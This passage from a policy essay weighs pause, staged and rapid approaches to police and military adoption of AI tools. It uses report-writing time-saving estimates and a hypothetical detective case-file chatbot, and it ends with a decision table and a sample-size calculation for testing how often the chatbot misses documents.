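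A separate bill from Senator Adam Schiff would require formal reviews before the armed forces field weapons that use AI, and again after significant changes to the AI. If every new model counted as a significant change, the 30-day target would leave very little time for the review. For many uses, the department could meet both demands by keeping a fixed set of tests ready and running them on each release. It couldn't meet both for a use that needs months of observation, so the older model should stay in service for that use until the tests are done.

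Police are not in an arms race of this kind. Fraudsters use AI, and a fraud squad may need better software to keep up with them, but criminals gain no advantage when an officer takes 25 minutes to write up a burglary. The closest equivalent in policing is the competition among the companies that sell police these tools.

### Staff shortages and backlogs

For police, the argument for speed is that they don't have enough people. The Future Policing Institute's *The Utility and Challenge of AI and Police Report Writing* calls report-writing tools "tremendous time savers" at a time of acute staff shortages, but warns that police don't adequately understand how the tools work. In a survey that the Federation of American Scientists cites, 62% of officers spent more than two hours a day on reports.

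A force whose 300 patrol officers each spent two hours per shift on reports, over 220 shifts a year, would spend 132,000 hours on them. If AI saved 80% of that time, as some suppliers have claimed, the force would gain the equivalent of 60 full-time officers. At 20%, the most favourable end of the range in the Manchester trial, it would gain 15. The trial's central finding was no significant difference, so the force may gain none. The National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing* counts two studies with random assignment, neither of which reproduced the savings that early adopters reported. The shortage is real, but the evidence that AI report-writing tools relieve it is weak.

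Backlogs of evidence make a better case for faster adoption. If nobody has time to read a suspect's phone messages, a victim waits and an innocent suspect may stay under investigation for months. A pause prolongs that harm, and people who argue for one should take this into account. PoliceAI expects its tools for digital evidence to free the equivalent of 3,000 officers a year, about 2% of the officers in England and Wales. But it made that projection before the pilots were complete, and a model's omissions are especially hard to notice in this kind of work.

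### A chatbot for case files

A hypothetical American city police force has 400 officers, 60 of them detectives. A supplier offers it a chatbot that reads reports, witness statements and phone downloads, answers questions about a case and writes summaries. A detective who inherits a case currently takes about six hours to read the file, and the chief hopes the chatbot will cut that to four.

Under Relins and Birks's proposal, the force would first classify the product as general-purpose, however the supplier describes it. It would then ask whether a search tool that only returns original documents could meet the need, and buy one if so. If not, it would record the reasons and wait, though it could lend closed files to researchers in the meantime. The independent body would eventually authorise particular uses of one version of the model, perhaps finding statements but not summarising them.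 No such body exists in the United States, so the project would stop at the waiting stage for now.

A staged project would start with the six-hour figure, a list of the AI that staff already use, and training for the people who will negotiate the contract. The force would screen out prohibited uses and classify the chatbot as a substantial risk. The chief would approve the purchase in writing. The contract would give the force the right to refuse updates, bar the supplier from training on the force's data without consent, and let independent experts test the system. After tests on closed cases, a group of detectives would use the chatbot for at least six months. The force would then decide whether to extend its use, and to which kinds of case.

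The right to refuse updates matters because some suppliers release a new model about every three months. Without a fixed version, the force could finish its pilot with a different model from the one it started with.

The Pentagon didn't write its strategy for police, but a chief who followed it would check that the chatbot was lawful and secure, give it to all 60 detectives within a month, and waive any internal rule that slowed them down. The force would collect complaints, install each new model promptly, and judge the project mainly by how much detectives used the chatbot and whether they cleared more cases.

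The same finding could therefore lead to quite different decisions.

| Finding | Pause | Staged | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain search tool does the job | Buy the search tool | Buy it, or justify the chatbot in writing | Carry on |
| The chatbot misses key documents more often than detectives do | Refuse authorisation | Stop, or fix it and test again | Fix it during use |
| Checking uses up the time saved | Not decisive, if the tool is safe | Stop | Carry on if use is high |
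| The supplier won't let the force refuse updates | Refuse authorisation | Find another supplier | Carry on |
| Detectives ask it to name the likeliest suspect | Suspend it | Reassess at once | Carry on if lawful |

The second finding should matter most, and it is the hardest for one force to establish. Suppose detectives overlook a decisive document, such as an alibi statement, in 5% of files and the chatbot overlooks one in 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the force would need to have detectives and the chatbot each review the same 430 or so closed files. If it closes 50 suitable cases a year, collecting them would take more than eight years. Ten forces of the same size could pool a year's files and run the test without using the chatbot on live cases. Each would need to supply about 43 files, which would take its detectives about 260 hours to read at six hours a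 file.
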